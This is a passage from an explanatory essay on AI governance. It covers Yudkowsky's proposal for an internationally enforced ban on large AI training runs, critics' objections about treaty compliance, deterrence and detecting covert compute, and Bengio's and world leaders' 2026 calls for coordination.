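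That example suggests partial measures can be worth more than his argument implies. The national ban fell short of his standard, but it gave its drafters a reason to think about other countries. Even 5 percent less research has value if people use the delay to negotiate a treaty or make progress on alignment.

He called most of the scientists and other public figures who had signed the extinction statement, a list headed by Hinton and Bengio, "relative latecomers" who hadn't begun to grasp all the reasons to worry. But he thought that what they had already accepted was enough to justify the policy.

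He gave an example of how governments would enforce a ban. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data center, the United States and China should tell it to shut the center down and threaten to destroy it with conventional weapons if it refused. He didn't think North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the exchange. He wanted governments to state this policy plainly in advance, because he thinks wars often begin when one side misreads another's threat. His main precedent was the effort to limit nuclear weapons, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite hating each other.

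A LessWrong critic answered that law couldn't do this. North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia later invaded. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because both expected to lose it, but leaders think they could win the AI race. The critic also thought a treaty that only honest countries obeyed would be worse than none, because the most careful companies would stop while dictatorships carried on in secret. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons for more than 15 years after agreeing to give them up.

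One reader replied that North Korea, though highly motivated, took 21 years after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty to carry out its first nuclear test. This is a good answer if the purpose of a treaty is to gain time. The same reader thought China would need years to catch up if the Americans stopped, so even a treaty that eventually failed might gain a decade.

The critic's argument about payoffs is stronger. In the earlier example, a government that valued victory at 100 was very hard to deter. But suppose it also counts losing control of a superintelligence as a loss of 1,000. If it puts the chance of that above 9 percent, the bid isn't worth making even if nobody would detect it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, makes this argument when it says that leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, because they don't want to die either.

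Both sides of this dispute think a treaty depends on what leaders believe. The critic considers agreement on the danger nearly impossible and compares AI with climate change, where governments did little even though scientists agreed. The reader thinks people outside the technology industry readily accept that machines much smarter than humans would be dangerous, but don't expect anyone to build them. In the reader's view, mass unemployment or a serious accident could quickly change that expectation.

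The two also disagreed about whether inspectors could find violators. Enriching uranium takes large, distinctive factories, but the critic thought a country could train an AI on tens of thousands of ordinary servers spread across many places. If 30,000 servers each contributed 2 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over six months but would need more than ten years to match the estimate for GPT-4. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen both times considerably. Such a secret program could therefore break the treaty but would probably stay far behind today's systems unless its researchers found much more efficient methods. The critic expected a treaty to encourage researchers to look for those methods.

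### From proposals to politics

Another reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, accepted Yudkowsky's case for a law but asked who would pass it. Its author pointed out that most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. The author argued that politicians rarely act on an issue unless they could lose an election over it, and that companies that oppose regulation were already spending heavily on campaigns. The post ended by promoting a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who has funded much AI safety work. Commenters said that several organizations were already lobbying politicians, and one doubted that Moskovitz could win. The author answered that even a losing campaign would attract press coverage and show politicians that voters cared.

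Bengio told Wiblin that he had spoken to at least a dozen governments in the previous year, and that most still expected future AI to be only slightly better than what they had. He could change people's minds in conversations lasting hours, but rarely through newspaper articles or television interviews. He was more hopeful that governments could move fast once the public was alarmed, as they had in the first weeks of the pandemic.

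Bengio's requests have also moved toward MIRI's. He wants governments to fund research on verification so that the United States and China could sign a treaty without having to trust each other. He also wants companies to stop using AIs they can't trust to design the next ones, which he calls the most dangerous bet they are making. In September 2026 he told AFP that humanity was losing control of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Yudkowsky had been making the same comparison since 2023, though he has been far more specific than Bengio about airstrikes.

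Governments have begun to organize, but not to halt AI development. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, while the United States continued to rely on executive action and companies' own plans, without a treaty. At the UN in September, several world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter three and a half years earlier. He welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination and said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.
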